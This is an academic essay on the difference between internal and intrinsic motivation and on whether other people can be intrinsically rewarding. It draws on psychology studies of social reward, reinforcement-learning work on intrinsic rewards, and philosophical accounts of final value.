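# Internal and intrinsic motivation, and whether other people can be intrinsically rewarding

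## What rewards are, and what makes a reward social

A woman phones an old friend, with no favour to ask and no urgent news. They talk for forty minutes, mostly about nothing important, and she hangs up in a better mood. Most psychologists would agree that the call rewarded her, but it is harder to say what made it rewarding. The friend, or talking with the friend, may be rewarding in itself. Or the friend may be a means to something else, such as relief from boredom, a little approval, or a favour she might need later.

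Research on this question in psychology, neuroscience and learning theory relies on two distinctions that people often confuse. The first is between *internal* rewards, which arise inside the agent, and *external* rewards, which arise outside it. The second is between *intrinsically* motivated activities, which people pursue for their own sake, and *extrinsically* motivated ones, which they pursue for some separable outcome. Motivation can be internal and still extrinsic. Hunger, for example, is internal, but someone who eats only to get rid of it is eating for an outcome. Other people are hard to classify under either distinction. When someone calls a friend and feels better, the friend is outside her but the good mood is inside her.

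### Reward and its relatives

Báez-Mendoza and Schultz (2013), in *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, define rewards as events or objects that produce learning, prompt approach and bring positive emotion. The phone call has all three effects if the woman gets into the habit of ringing on Sundays, reaches for the phone readily and enjoys the talk. The three effects need not occur together. Psychologists also use a narrower term, *reinforcer*, for an event that changes how likely the behaviour before it is to recur, whether or not anyone enjoys the event.

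In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns by trial and error, a reward is a number. The program receives one after each step and learns to choose actions that make the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … as large as possible, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A situation can have a high value without giving any reward itself. With γ at 0.9, a square on a game board from which the next move gives no reward and the one after it gives 10 has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Suppose the program keeps moving towards another agent. Either its programmer wrote a rule that rewards closeness, or the other agent tends to stand near something that gives a reward. The behaviour can look identical in the two cases. The programmer can tell them apart by reading the rule, but nobody can read such a rule for the woman on the phone.

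Philosophers have older terms for this contrast, *final* and *instrumental* value. Something has final value if it is worth having as an end, and instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to. A train ticket to the coast has instrumental value, and the afternoon on the beach, for most people, has final value. Someone who rings a friend only for lifts to the airport values that friend instrumentally.

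Rewards can also be classed as *primary* or *secondary*, depending on whether their value is learned. A primary reward works without prior learning, while a secondary reward, such as money, becomes rewarding through association with other rewards. In *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards*, Matyjek, Meliss and colleagues (2020) class a mother's closeness, which satisfies an infant's need for touch, as a primary social reward and a thumbs-up on Facebook as a secondary one. They also class a smile as primary, but Bojkovska (2025), in *Understanding Social Reward*, a master's thesis reviewing experiments on humans, infers that smiles get their value from experience, because people learn that someone who smiles is more likely to accept them. Some researchers go further and hold that all social rewards are secondary, learned early in life because other people provide food and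 shelter.

Resolving that argument won't settle the question about the caller. Even if her fondness for company began with being fed by the people who held her, she may now call her friend with no thought of food and no further purpose. How something became rewarding doesn't determine why a person seeks it now. A person can seek a secondary reward as an end, or a primary reward as a means, as when a guest eats a second helping to please the cook.

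*Wanting* is the pull towards a reward, and *liking* is the pleasure of having it. Someone who checks his phone every few minutes for messages that give him little joy wants them more than he likes them. A reluctant guest who enjoys the party once he is there shows the reverse. The difference may matter clinically. *The rewarding nature of social interactions* (Krach, Paulus and colleagues, 2010) reports a hypothesis that in disorders such as schizophrenia, people may still enjoy company but lack the drive to seek it. The distinction also matters for research methods, because an animal working for access to a companion is evidence of wanting, while a person's rating of a conversation afterwards is evidence of liking.

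*Homeostatic* motivation, finally, grows as a regulated state moves away from its set point and fades as the state returns. Thirst is the standard example, because the first glass of water is far more rewarding than the fourth. If the desire for company works this way, the woman should be keener to ring after a week alone than after a weekend full of visitors. That pattern would not show whether she wants her friend or just wants the lack of company to end.

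### Five things a friend might supply

"People are rewarding" can mean at least five different things. One way to distinguish them is to ask what substitute would have left the caller just as content.

If she wanted her friend's *presence or touch*, an evening on the same sofa in silence would have been better than a phone call. If she wanted *approval*, a message praising her new job might have been enough, without any conversation. Reputation belongs with approval, and Báez-Mendoza and Schultz point out that it depends on how others see a person, not on how she sees herself. If she wanted *interaction*, a game of cards would have worked about as well as talking. If she wanted to be *understood*, she needed someone who could grasp why this particular week was hard, which a stranger making conversation or a flatterer praising her could not do.

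The caller may also care about the friend's *welfare*. Suppose the friend has been ill and the caller wants her to be well. Good news from a third party would completely satisfy that wish, even if the two never spoke again. The caller is not aiming at her own experience, although she will presumably be glad. Godman, Nagatsu and Salmela (2014) argue in *The Social Motivation Hypothesis for Prosocial Behavior* that helping others appeals to people because of the social rewards they anticipate. If that is right in general, much apparent concern for a friend's welfare is motivated by what the helper expects in return, such as company or approval.

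Ordinary friendship involves all five at once, so a single experiment rarely isolates one. Experimenters can test whether a rat finds presence and touch rewarding, but they have no obvious way to test whether it feels understood. They can study concern for welfare by having people give money away, but approval also plays a part if anyone is watching. Evidence that other people are rewarding in one sense is not automatically evidence that they are rewarding in another.

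### What makes a reward social

Báez-Mendoza and Schultz define social rewards broadly, as rewards like any others except that they occur in a social context. They classify them by who acts and who receives the reward. A person who watches others both acts and receives the reward. With praise or a pleasant touch, someone else acts and the person receives the reward. In charitable giving, the person acts for another's benefit, and the choice can be rewarding in itself. Another kind is vicarious reward, the pleasure of seeing someone else receive something good.

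The scheme doesn't fit the phone call well, because both women act and both receive several times a minute. "Occurring in a social context" is also a broad criterion. Bojkovska observes that cake eaten alone is a non-social reward, while sharing food with friends makes the meal a social one, and concludes that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. Matyjek and colleagues make the same point with money, which researchers routinely use as the non-social comparison even though it would not exist without a collective agreement about what it is for.

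Tamir and Hughes (2018), in *Social Rewards*, observe that most social acts bring a person only slightly nearer to an ultimate goal such as a strong bond. One Sunday call hardly changes a friendship, so the drive to make it may come from its *proximal* value, meaning whatever the act is worth at the time. They recommend two complementary methods for studying that value. An experimenter can decontextualise an encounter by reducing it to a basic element, such as a smiling face or another person's mere presence, and testing whether that element is still rewarding. Or the experimenter can recontextualise it by putting back the relationship and the motives and observing how the value changes. In Bojkovska's example of recontextualising, a friend's smile is rewarding to someone who is cooperating with the friend but not to someone competing against him, and in competition the friend's frown can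 become the reward.

Removing context can show that a smile alone has some value, but not that this is the value that motivates people in ordinary life. Any value that depends on the whole encounter will be lost. Proximal value is also different from final value. Approval given on the spot is proximal, but someone who calls a friend to get it is still using the friend as a means.

Researchers who study smiles disagree about how much context a social reward needs. Krach and colleagues argue that a smile's value depends on how the recipient interprets it, so a smiling face is not rewarding in itself. In their view, this interpretation requires *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what another person thinks and feels. They too point to competition, where a beaten opponent's sorrow can be welcome. Matyjek and colleagues add a stricter condition, that a social reward needs "intention and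 direction from the observer to the observed". They argue that a smile on a screen rewards a participant only if she believes to some extent that it responds to what she did. They don't think a face is necessary, and they count as a social reward a green tick that, in one experiment, meant other people had accepted the participant. Tamir and Hughes, by contrast, hold that some basic cues keep their value with almost no context.

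Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "social". The claim that an undirected smile has no reward value at all is empirical, and it is doubtful, since people will look at a pleasant face in a photograph as they will look at a pleasant landscape. Refusing to call whatever value it has *social* is a proposal about usage. There is some reason to accept the proposal, because a smile aimed at the participant expresses a little approval, while one aimed at nobody offers at most a faint form of presence. An experimenter who uses the two kinds of smile interchangeably is therefore studying different things.

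### Pictures for people, company for rats

In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues systematically reviewed what experiments on "social reward" use as the reward. They searched three large databases and two preprint servers, up to 18 May 2022, for experiments with "social reward" or a close variant in the title, abstract or keywords. They kept 384 studies, 276 on humans and 108 on animals, with 42,118 participants and subjects in total. Of the animal studies, 79% used rodents. For each study, the reviewers recorded what the experimenters called a social reward and how they measured it.

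| | Human studies | Animal studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another individual present when the reward comes | 15% | 95% |
| Two-way exchange | 17% | 82% |
| Median length of the reward | about 2 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Partner or stimulus new to the subject | 76% | 57% |
| Measures of learning | 14% | 56% |
| Brain activity measured as the reward arrives | 44% | 13% |

In 79% of human studies, participants look at a screen, often at a face or a smile, and often as feedback on a small task. Animals typically meet another animal instead. Even among the human studies with two-way exchange, 79% used a screen. Brain scanning explains much of this reliance on screens, because it requires stillness, many short trials and closely matched comparisons. But scanning doesn't rule out live contact. Stijovic and colleagues mention experiments, outside their sample, in which people in a scanner talked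 with someone through a screen.

The human studies cover the five senses above unevenly. Feedback on performance appears in 51% of them and feedback on the participant herself in 22%, and both are largely approval. Prosocial actions, the nearest thing to another's welfare, appear in 5%. Being understood has no category of its own; the closest is social closeness, at 7%. Only 10% of human studies involved a person close to the participant, so very little of what experimenters have presented to people as social rewards resembles the Sunday phone call, a live conversation with an old friend.

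The figures don't cover the whole field. They leave out most researchers who write "social reinforcement" or "social incentive" instead, and some well-known experiments not described by the phrase in a title or abstract. Stijovic and colleagues also did not grade the studies' quality, so their review gives no estimate of how rewarding anything is. They propose two scales for describing what is social about a stimulus: *immediacy*, how closely two individuals act and respond in step, and *intimacy*, how much the senses take in. A phone call would rate high on immediacy and low on intimacy. They acknowledge that the scales apply to any social stimulus, pleasant or not. An insult delivered face to face scores as high as a kind word delivered the same way, so the scales help define "social" but not "reward".

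The gap between the two literatures limits the support for general claims such as "mammals find company rewarding". Suppose a rat comes to prefer the chamber where it spent ten minutes with another rat, and a student's brain responds to a two-second photograph of a stranger smiling. Experimenters would report both as social reward. The rat has shown learning and approach, two of the three effects in Báez-Mendoza and Schultz's definition, in response to an animal it could smell and touch, whereas the student may have shown neither. Stijovic and colleagues note that researchers who work with humans often assume that a stimulus is rewarding, or justify the assumption by citing earlier studies in which such stimuli activated the brain's reward circuits. There is then little independent behavioural evidence for the argument that smiles must be rewarding because they activate those circuits.

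Findings about one kind of social reward may not apply to another. If people placed almost no value on photographs of smiling strangers, that would not be evidence that they don't value friends. If rats work hard for a companion, that does little to explain why people like getting a thumbs-up, because a thumbs-up, unlike a cage-mate, is a symbol. There is some evidence that people weigh symbolic and directly experienced rewards differently even when choosing between them. Anyone making a claim across species therefore has to specify which sense of "rewarding" they mean and cite experiments that tested that sense in each species.

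## Why an internal reward is not always an intrinsic one

Researchers often use "intrinsic" as if it meant "internal". *Improving the Survival Time of Multiagents in Social Dilemmas*, an article on simulated agents with artificial emotions, equates intrinsic motivation with behaviour driven by internal reward. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, roboticists who build robots to interact with people have mostly treated intrinsic motivation as meeting the robot's internal needs. A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low has an internal need, but it is not intrinsically motivated, because it is acting for a separable outcome, like someone who eats only to get rid of hunger.

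### Three reasons for doing homework

In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan argue that this usage confuses two distinctions. They work in developmental robotics, a field that builds robots that learn gradually from experience, as infants do. They use "internal" and "external" only for where a reward arises, so any reward from a social partner is external. Whether a motivation is intrinsic depends on the kind of reward, not on where it arises.

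Oudeyer and Kaplan describe three children who all do their homework thoroughly. The first works because his parents will punish him otherwise. His motivation is external because the pressure comes from his parents, and extrinsic because he is trying to avoid punishment. The second expects the work to help him get the job he dreams of. Oudeyer and Kaplan class his motivation as internal because nobody is pushing him, but it is still extrinsic because he is working for the job. The third finds a maths problem as much fun as a video game, so his motivation is both internal and intrinsic.

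Oudeyer and Kaplan define internal motivation by where the reward arises, but the job the ambitious child wants will come from an employer. They seem to call his motivation internal because his reason for working is his own. But the first child's fear of punishment is in his own head too. In their review *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, the psychologists Ryan and Deci (2000) use nearly the same two students and describe the difference as one of autonomy. Both are extrinsically motivated, but the ambitious one endorses the work and feels he has a choice, while the frightened one merely complies.

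Ryan and Deci also describe a clearer case of motivation that is internal but extrinsic, which they call *introjection*. An introjected student works to avoid guilt or to keep up her pride. She produces the guilt and pride herself, but her motivation is still extrinsic because she is working for an outcome other than the work.

One person can also have both kinds of motivation at once. Oudeyer and Kaplan imagine a child who loves tennis, doesn't much like cycling, and has to cycle to the court. The cycling is internally but extrinsically motivated, and the tennis is intrinsically motivated. Another child may love the cycling and put up with the tennis, so we can't classify either activity without knowing who is doing it. As Ryan and Deci put it, intrinsic motivation exists in the relation between a person and an activity.

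Oudeyer and Kaplan give no example of a child whose motivation is both external and intrinsic. Such a case is hard to imagine, because when a child does something for fun, the enjoyment has to come from the child. In their examples, then, intrinsic motivation is always internal, but many internal motivations are not intrinsic.

### "For its own sake"

Ryan and Deci define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". The definition grew out of objections to two older theories. B. F. Skinner held that rewards such as food or money motivate all behaviour, but his critics answered that some activities are rewarding in themselves. Clark Hull held that all behaviour comes from physiological drives such as hunger, or from motives learned through them, but his critics answered that some activities satisfy psychological needs,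 such as the need to feel competent. Some psychologists therefore define intrinsic motivation by how interesting the task is, and others by the satisfaction a person gets from doing it.

To measure intrinsic motivation, experimenters often use what Ryan and Deci call the "free choice" method. Participants work on a task, with or without a reward. The experimenter then tells them they don't have to do any more and leaves them alone with the task and some other things to do. The longer they spend on the task, the more intrinsically motivated the experimenter takes them to be. This inference holds only if participants have no extrinsic reason to continue, such as the hope of approval. Someone who suspects that the experimenter is still watching may carry on to look keen.

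Oudeyer and Kaplan remark in passing that a definition of this kind can be circular. One possible example is a woman who does crosswords when nobody pays or praises her for it. A psychologist says she does them for their own sake, but she also gets the satisfaction of finishing. If that satisfaction counts as a separable consequence, then nobody does anything for its own sake. If it doesn't count, the psychologist has to explain why her satisfaction is "inherent" in the crossword while a full stomach is a separable consequence of eating. Replying that crosswords are intrinsically motivated and eating isn't would be circular, because that is the difference the psychologist has to explain.

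A partial answer is to ask whether the person could get the same outcome without the activity. A feeding tube would end a patient's hunger without any eating, but only playing tennis gives anyone the enjoyment of playing tennis. However, the result depends on how finely one describes the outcome. The woman could get *relief from boredom* from television, but not *the pleasure of solving this crossword*. So the definition isn't empty, but it leaves hard cases to the judgement of whoever is describing them. It is even less useful to someone who wants to build an intrinsically motivated machine. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued that psychologists' accounts are not operational, and are sometimes inconsistent, when one tries to express them in terms of reinforcement learning.

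### Berlyne's replacement

Oudeyer and Kaplan's preferred definition comes from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who in the 1960s studied what makes people and animals explore. He found that exploration depended most on properties such as novelty, surprise, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity. He called these *collative* because each depends on collating, or comparing, pieces of information. A sound, for example, is surprising only compared with what the listener expected.

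Oudeyer and Kaplan count an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends primarily on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean. Seeking surprising situations of any sort therefore qualifies, but seeking food to maintain the body's energy does not, because a reward for food has to treat one particular quantity, energy, as special.

Suppose a robot has one sensor for its battery level and another for room temperature, and an engineer swaps the two wires. A reward for surprise still works, because it only compares predicted numbers with actual ones, but a reward for a full battery now makes the robot seek warm rooms.

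Berlyne counted some information-seeking as extrinsic, such as looking things up to solve a practical problem or to gain the social status that comes with being learned. He claimed that collative properties can drive exploration without any extrinsic motive.

The evidence for that claim is good. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, describes older experiments in which rats crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Two observations count against the explanation Hull's followers could offer, that exploring had become a secondary reward because it had so often led to food. Children explore very soon after birth, before exploring can have led to food many times. Exploration also stays rewarding when food doesn't follow, whereas a secondary reward loses its power unless the primary reward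 keeps following it.

*Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes a more controlled test. On each trial, a monkey had an even chance of a large or a small reward. Before receiving it, the monkey chose between two images. One changed into a pattern that showed which reward was coming, and the other changed into a pattern that gave no information. The choice did not affect the reward, yet the monkeys came to prefer the informative image. In a later experiment, they chose it even when doing so meant getting slightly less juice.

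That is strong evidence that animals can value information apart from any extra juice it brings. But it doesn't fit Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion perfectly, because the information was about juice. The experiment doesn't show whether the monkeys would have given up juice to learn something of no importance to them. Oudeyer and colleagues write that the value of a source of information depends partly on what the information means.

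The criterion also classifies some cases in ways that ordinary speakers would find odd. A man who isn't hungry but lingers over a good cheese seems to be eating it for its own sake, but under Berlyne's criterion his motivation is extrinsic unless he enjoys the cheese for its novelty. Oudeyer and Kaplan also count a preference for *familiar* situations as intrinsic, although it discourages exploration, because familiarity too is a comparison between what one expected and what one got. The criterion is clear enough to program because it leaves out part of what people mean when they say that they do something for its own sake.

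### Inside the animal, outside the agent

The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, an agent and an environment. The agent senses the state of the environment and acts, and a component called the *critic* converts the resulting state into a number, the reward. The critic is in the environment's box, so every reward appears to be external.

Barto argues that this impression comes from treating the whole animal as the agent. The agent is only the part of the animal that learns from reward, and everything else is its environment, including the rest of the animal's body and brain. Barto divides this environment into the external environment, which is the world around the animal, and the internal environment, which is everything inside the animal except the learning component. The critic, which corresponds roughly to the brain's reward system, is part of the internal environment.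 It has to be outside the agent because an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself any reward it liked and would have no reason to learn anything else.

When a thirsty animal drinks from a stream, its senses and its thirst together produce a signal in its brain, and that signal goes to the part that learns. If we call that part the agent, the reward signal comes from outside the agent but inside the animal, and the water that triggered it is outside both. So whether the reward is internal depends on whether we mean internal to the animal or internal to the agent.

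Whether a reward is internal or external also depends on whether "reward" refers to an object or event or to the signal it triggers in the brain. Barto calls the objects and events rewards, and the signals produced by reward neurons in the brain *reward signals*. A word of praise comes from another person, but the signal it triggers is in the listener's head. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) conclude that "all rewards are internal" and that the distinction between internal and external is not useful. They are referring to signals, whereas Oudeyer and Kaplan, who do recognise external rewards, are referring to the things that social partners and others provide, so the two positions are compatible.

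If every reward signal arises inside the animal, then being "computed inside" hardly distinguishes one signal from another, whether it is the sting of a punishment, the taste of sugar or the pleasure of solving a puzzle. Barto considers calling reward signals extrinsic if outside events trigger them and intrinsic if they arise from internal activity alone. He rejects this distinction because both kinds depend on things inside and outside the animal. Food is outside the animal, but its value depends on the animal's inner state, and curiosity usually needs an outside object. He does grant that memories and expectations, which are internal, play a special part in curiosity.

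Mathematical definitions have the same problem. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review, defines an extrinsic reward function as a function of the agent's state and action. Barto points out that the state can include the animal's memories and its model of the world. A reward for surprise is then also a function of the state, so the definition would count it as extrinsic. The definition works only if one first decides which internal facts to leave out of the state.

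*Learning autonomy in two or three steps* discusses Baldassarre's proposal that extrinsic motivations respond to needs in the visceral body, such as hunger, while intrinsic ones respond to changes in knowledge and skill, which the brain detects directly. Both kinds are internal, so here too an internal motivation can be extrinsic. The paper objects that, strictly read, the proposal allows extrinsic motivation only after a bodily need has developed. That would make it hard to classify people who buy food for the next day when they are full.

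### Rewards that a search for fitness produces

Singh and colleagues asked which rewards evolution would be likely to build into a learning animal. They separated the agent's reward from *fitness*, a score that the agent never sees. They gave a simulated agent a reward function r, put it in a randomly chosen environment and let it learn for a lifetime. This produced a history h, with fitness F(h). The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average F(h) over many environments. Singh and colleagues searched for it by trying thousands of reward functions.

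In one experiment, the agent moved around a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry, and none for drinking. But a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. Of 3,240 reward functions, the best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst. But if drinking was too rewarding, the agent drank so much that it didn't eat enough.

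The other experiment had two boxes in place of the food and water. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat the food inside before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could earn fitness. The best reward function still made opening boxes slightly rewarding. The agent spent the first half of its life opening boxes, so it was ready to eat when food appeared. Agents with rewards based only on fitness had to start learning at that point.

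Singh and colleagues describe the reward for water as extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes as intrinsic, because the latter produced something like play. Both rewards were internal and built in from the start, so location can't be the difference between them. Barto later suggested a continuum, in which the rewards we call extrinsic have a short and reliable connection to evolutionary success and those we call intrinsic have a longer and less certain one.

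The continuum concerns where a reward came from, which doesn't settle why an individual pursues the reward now, as with the caller's fondness for company. Ryan and Deci note that play and exploration clearly benefit animals, but that animals don't seem to do them for that benefit. The continuum also conflicts with Berlyne's criterion over the boxes. The reward function there refers to a particular thing, a half-open box, and gives the same reward for the thousandth box as for the first. It doesn't compare information, so Oudeyer and Kaplan would have to call it extrinsic.

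The experiments show that a reward with no direct link to fitness can help a learning agent. They don't show that animals evolved such rewards, since Singh and colleagues themselves chose which features a reward could depend on and then selected among the resulting rewards. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation without a central selector, in which agents inherit slightly mutated reward functions from their parents and die of hunger or old age.

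### A robot with three rewards

An invented robot can serve as an illustration of how these definitions apply when the reward involves a person. The robot sits opposite a partner who moves her hands about, and it can receive three rewards:

- (a) 1 point whenever a caregiver presses a button;
- (b) 1 point whenever its camera detects a face;
- (c) its *learning progress* in predicting what the partner will do next.

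Oudeyer and Kaplan give a formula for learning progress, which they credit to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The robot predicts what will happen, observes what happens, and measures the distance between the two as its error, E. It then updates its predictor, repeats the prediction for the same situation, and measures the new error, E′. The reward is r = E − E′, so a drop in error from 0.40 to 0.25 gives a reward of 0.15.

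The two errors have to concern the same situation. Otherwise, as Oudeyer and Kaplan explain, a robot could get a large reward by watching a leaf in the wind, which is very hard to predict, and then turning to a white wall, which is very easy to predict. Its error would fall sharply even though it had learned nothing. The formula also differs from a reward for error itself, because with that reward the robot would keep being rewarded for watching the leaf even if its predictions never improved.

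| | (a) Button press | (b) Face detector | (c) Learning progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward while the robot is learning about its partner | 1 if someone presses | 1 | 0.15 |
| Reward once the partner is predictable | 1 if someone presses | 1 | 0 |
| Source of the reward | External | Internal | Internal |
| Berlyne's criterion | Extrinsic | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Ryan and Deci's definition, by analogy | Extrinsic | Arguable | Intrinsic |

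The button press is easy to classify as an extrinsic reward, because the caregiver decides when to give it and a robot that waves to get it is waving for a separable outcome. In Barto's scheme the reward signal still arises inside the robot, as all reward signals do, but that doesn't make the reward intrinsic.

Learning progress is internal and also intrinsic under Berlyne's criterion, because the formula compares two errors regardless of what the robot is predicting. A ball that produced the same errors would give the same reward of 0.15. Oudeyer and Kaplan allow the presence of a face to be one of the signals such a robot predicts, provided that the reward does not depend on its being a face. Even the caregiver's button could be part of (c), if the robot were rewarded for getting better at predicting when she would press it.

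The face detector's reward is internal but not intrinsic. The robot computes it without a caregiver, but the rule rewards faces specifically, just as hunger makes food rewarding. A photograph of a face would earn the point as well as a live partner would, and would keep earning it. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that adopts Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion, describes extrinsic reward as the output of a static function of the environment, and the face detector fits that description.

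A static reward can still be intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan also count a fixed reward for synchrony as intrinsic. The robot receives it when several of its sensory signals rise and fall together. This reward need not fade as the robot learns, but it is intrinsic because it depends on how the signals compare, regardless of their meaning. So (b) fails Berlyne's criterion because its rule depends on faces, and it would still fail if the points ran out after an hour.

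Ryan and Deci's definition is harder to apply because it refers to interest and enjoyment, and there is no reason to think this robot has either. Going only by what the robot pursues, one could argue that it looks at faces for their own sake, because seeing a face is all it gets from looking and the programmer gave it no further goal. The same reward may therefore be intrinsic under one definition and not under the other, and the choice of definition largely determines whether a reward that depends on another person can count as intrinsic.

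## Whether a reward that depends on another person can count as intrinsic

Some researchers define intrinsic reward in a way that excludes social rewards. *A Multidimensional View on Social and Non-Social Rewards* lists eight dimensions on which rewards differ, including *source*. The paper calls a reward intrinsic if it originates within the person, as when someone feels curious, and extrinsic if it comes from outside, as food and praise do. Non-social rewards can be either, but social rewards are "by definition extrinsic as provided by others".

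### Where the reward comes from

Matyjek and colleagues wanted to help experimenters design fair comparisons, and knowing where a reward comes from is useful for that. But their rule classifies rewards by location, which is the wrong test for hunger, since hunger is internal but still extrinsic. It is also the wrong test for pleasant smells, which they count as external, like smiles. A man who stops on his way to work to smell a rose is clearly doing it for its own sake.

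The rule also judges curiosity and praise by different standards. Matyjek and colleagues classify curiosity by the feeling it produces, but praise by the thing received. Someone reading a detective novel wants to know who did it, and she gets the answer from a page that another person wrote. That answer comes from outside her, just as praise would, and in both cases the satisfaction arises inside her. This is again Barto's distinction between rewards and reward signals. Under either standard, applied consistently, curiosity and praise belong in the same category.

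Their discussion of infants shows how little "extrinsic" means in their usage. They class a mother's closeness and a smile as primary rewards, and these can also be extrinsic because whether a reward is primary doesn't depend on where it comes from. An infant reaching for his mother may want only to be close to her, but the source rule still makes his reward extrinsic. In Ryan and Deci's sense, "extrinsic" would mean that he was reaching for her to get something else.

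The word "provided" may also not fit every social reward. When two friends enjoy playing a piano duet, neither gives the other a reward, though neither could have had that enjoyment alone. The same authors define social rewards more broadly, as positive experiences *involving* other people, which includes the duet. So this definition doesn't imply that other people provide every social reward, at least not in the way they provide praise.

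### Valuing someone as an end

Philosophers have had a similar confusion about intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the traditional definition, the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", as if the two phrases meant the same thing. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that they differ. "In itself" describes where a thing's value comes from, and its opposite is extrinsic value, which comes from some other source. "For its own sake" describes how we value the thing, and its opposite is valuing it as a means. We can therefore value something as an end even if its value comes from outside it.

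Her best-known example, which Tucker quotes at length in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, is a mink coat. The coat's value depends on many facts about bodies, money and fashion. Nobody would care about coats, for instance, if human beings didn't feel the cold. But people who long for a mink coat won't accept a warmer plastic parka instead. They count the mink coat among the things they have always wanted, along with travel and peace of mind.

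Korsgaard also warned that if we merge the two distinctions, anything that is good because it is pleasant looks like a mere means to pleasure. People make a very similar mistake about the woman who phones her friend. Her friend's company is good for her partly because she enjoys it, and its value depends on her being the kind of creature that enjoys company, but it doesn't follow that she uses her friend as a means to enjoyment. *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* (Korsgaard, 1986) makes the general point that the value of most human ends depends on human needs and desires. If that kind of dependence disqualified a reward from being intrinsic, it would disqualify nearly all rewards, including puzzles and sunsets.

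*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) points out that "source" is ambiguous. The word can mean the features for which we value a thing, or whatever makes those features count. They compare this to chess, where a move is legal because of how the pieces stand on the board, but those positions matter only because of conventions that exist outside the board. In the same way, the caller may value her friend for being funny and frank, although she would value neither quality if she hadn't grown up among other people. Her upbringing is then a source only in the second sense.

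Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen also argue that we can value a thing for its own sake because of its relations to something else. Their example is a dress that matters to people only because Princess Diana owned it. If they are right, "because she is my oldest friend" can be a reason for valuing someone as an end, even though friendship is a relation. Tucker rejects the example and calls the dress's value sentimental. He argues that the dress would lose its value if Diana had been a villain, so its value derives from hers, and a thing whose value derives from something else's value can't be valuable for its own sake.

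That objection is a good one against dresses, pens and coats, but it is weaker against the case of a friend, because the explanation of why someone values Diana's dress ends with Diana herself. The objection matters more for keepsakes, such as a letter from someone who has died. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a similar case, a man who values his wedding ring for its association with his marriage. He values the ring neither for its own sake nor for its effects, so showing that somebody isn't using a thing as a means doesn't show that he values it as an end.

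The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) distinguishes valuing a connection to someone in its own right from acting for that person's sake. Suppose the friend gets a wonderful job offer in New Zealand. The caller has a reason to hope the friend turns it down if she values only their connection, but a reason to hope the friend accepts if she cares about the friend. Both attitudes treat something about another person as an end.

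A person can value another's good as an end without being intrinsically motivated to *help*. Someone who carries soup to a sick friend may want the friend's recovery for its own sake, but carrying the soup is a means to it, and she would happily stay at home if the friend got better without it. Intrinsic motivation is the desire to do an activity for its own sake, and what she wants for its own sake is an outcome. Psychologists who study work draw a similar distinction. In Grant's research on paid firefighters, wanting to help people through the job and enjoying the job were separate motives, and those high in both signed up for more overtime than those high in only one.

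### When the activity and its goal feel like one thing

Fishbach and Woolley review that research in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, where they defend a psychological theory that ignores where rewards come from. *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, by Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, defines intrinsic motivation as *means-ends fusion*, in which the person perceives the activity and its goal as a single thing. Someone walking through the park to get to work can easily say why she is walking, but someone out for a stroll may have no answer except that she wanted a stroll. Fusion comes in degrees, so a person can be more or less intrinsically motivated, and a paid job can be partly its own reward.

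Kruglanski and colleagues name four things that strengthen fusion, and the Sunday phone call can have all four. The activity and the goal have *occurred together many times*, since dozens of earlier calls have left the caller feeling close to her friend. The link is *unique* if nothing else gives her that closeness and she wants nothing else from the call. The two are *similar*, because confiding in someone is much more like being close to her than like getting a lift to the airport. And the benefit is *immediate*, because the closeness comes during the call.

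Fishbach and Woolley consider time with a close friend likely to be intrinsically motivated, even if the friends exchange no new information. In their view, old experiments on exploring animals showed that exploration can be its own end, but later psychologists wrongly took them to show that intrinsic motivation is simply curiosity. A traveller on an overnight flight to a country she is curious about, for example, is not enjoying the flight for its own sake.

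The experiments behind the theory mostly concern other activities. In one, Woolley and Fishbach asked people to think about either the immediate or the delayed benefits of watching a late-night news show. Those who thought about the immediate benefits were more intrinsically motivated to watch. In another, participants read an excerpt from a book for pay. Those who expected to be paid immediately enjoyed the reading more than those who expected to be paid in a month, and were more willing to keep reading in their free time. Uniqueness also matters, since children aged three to five ate less of a snack when an adult told them that it would also help them learn to read or count.

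If friendship works like snacks, telling the caller that her friend could get her a job should make the calls slightly less fun. This prediction is clear but uncertain, because friends are very different from carrots and the firefighter example shows that a second motive sometimes adds to the first.

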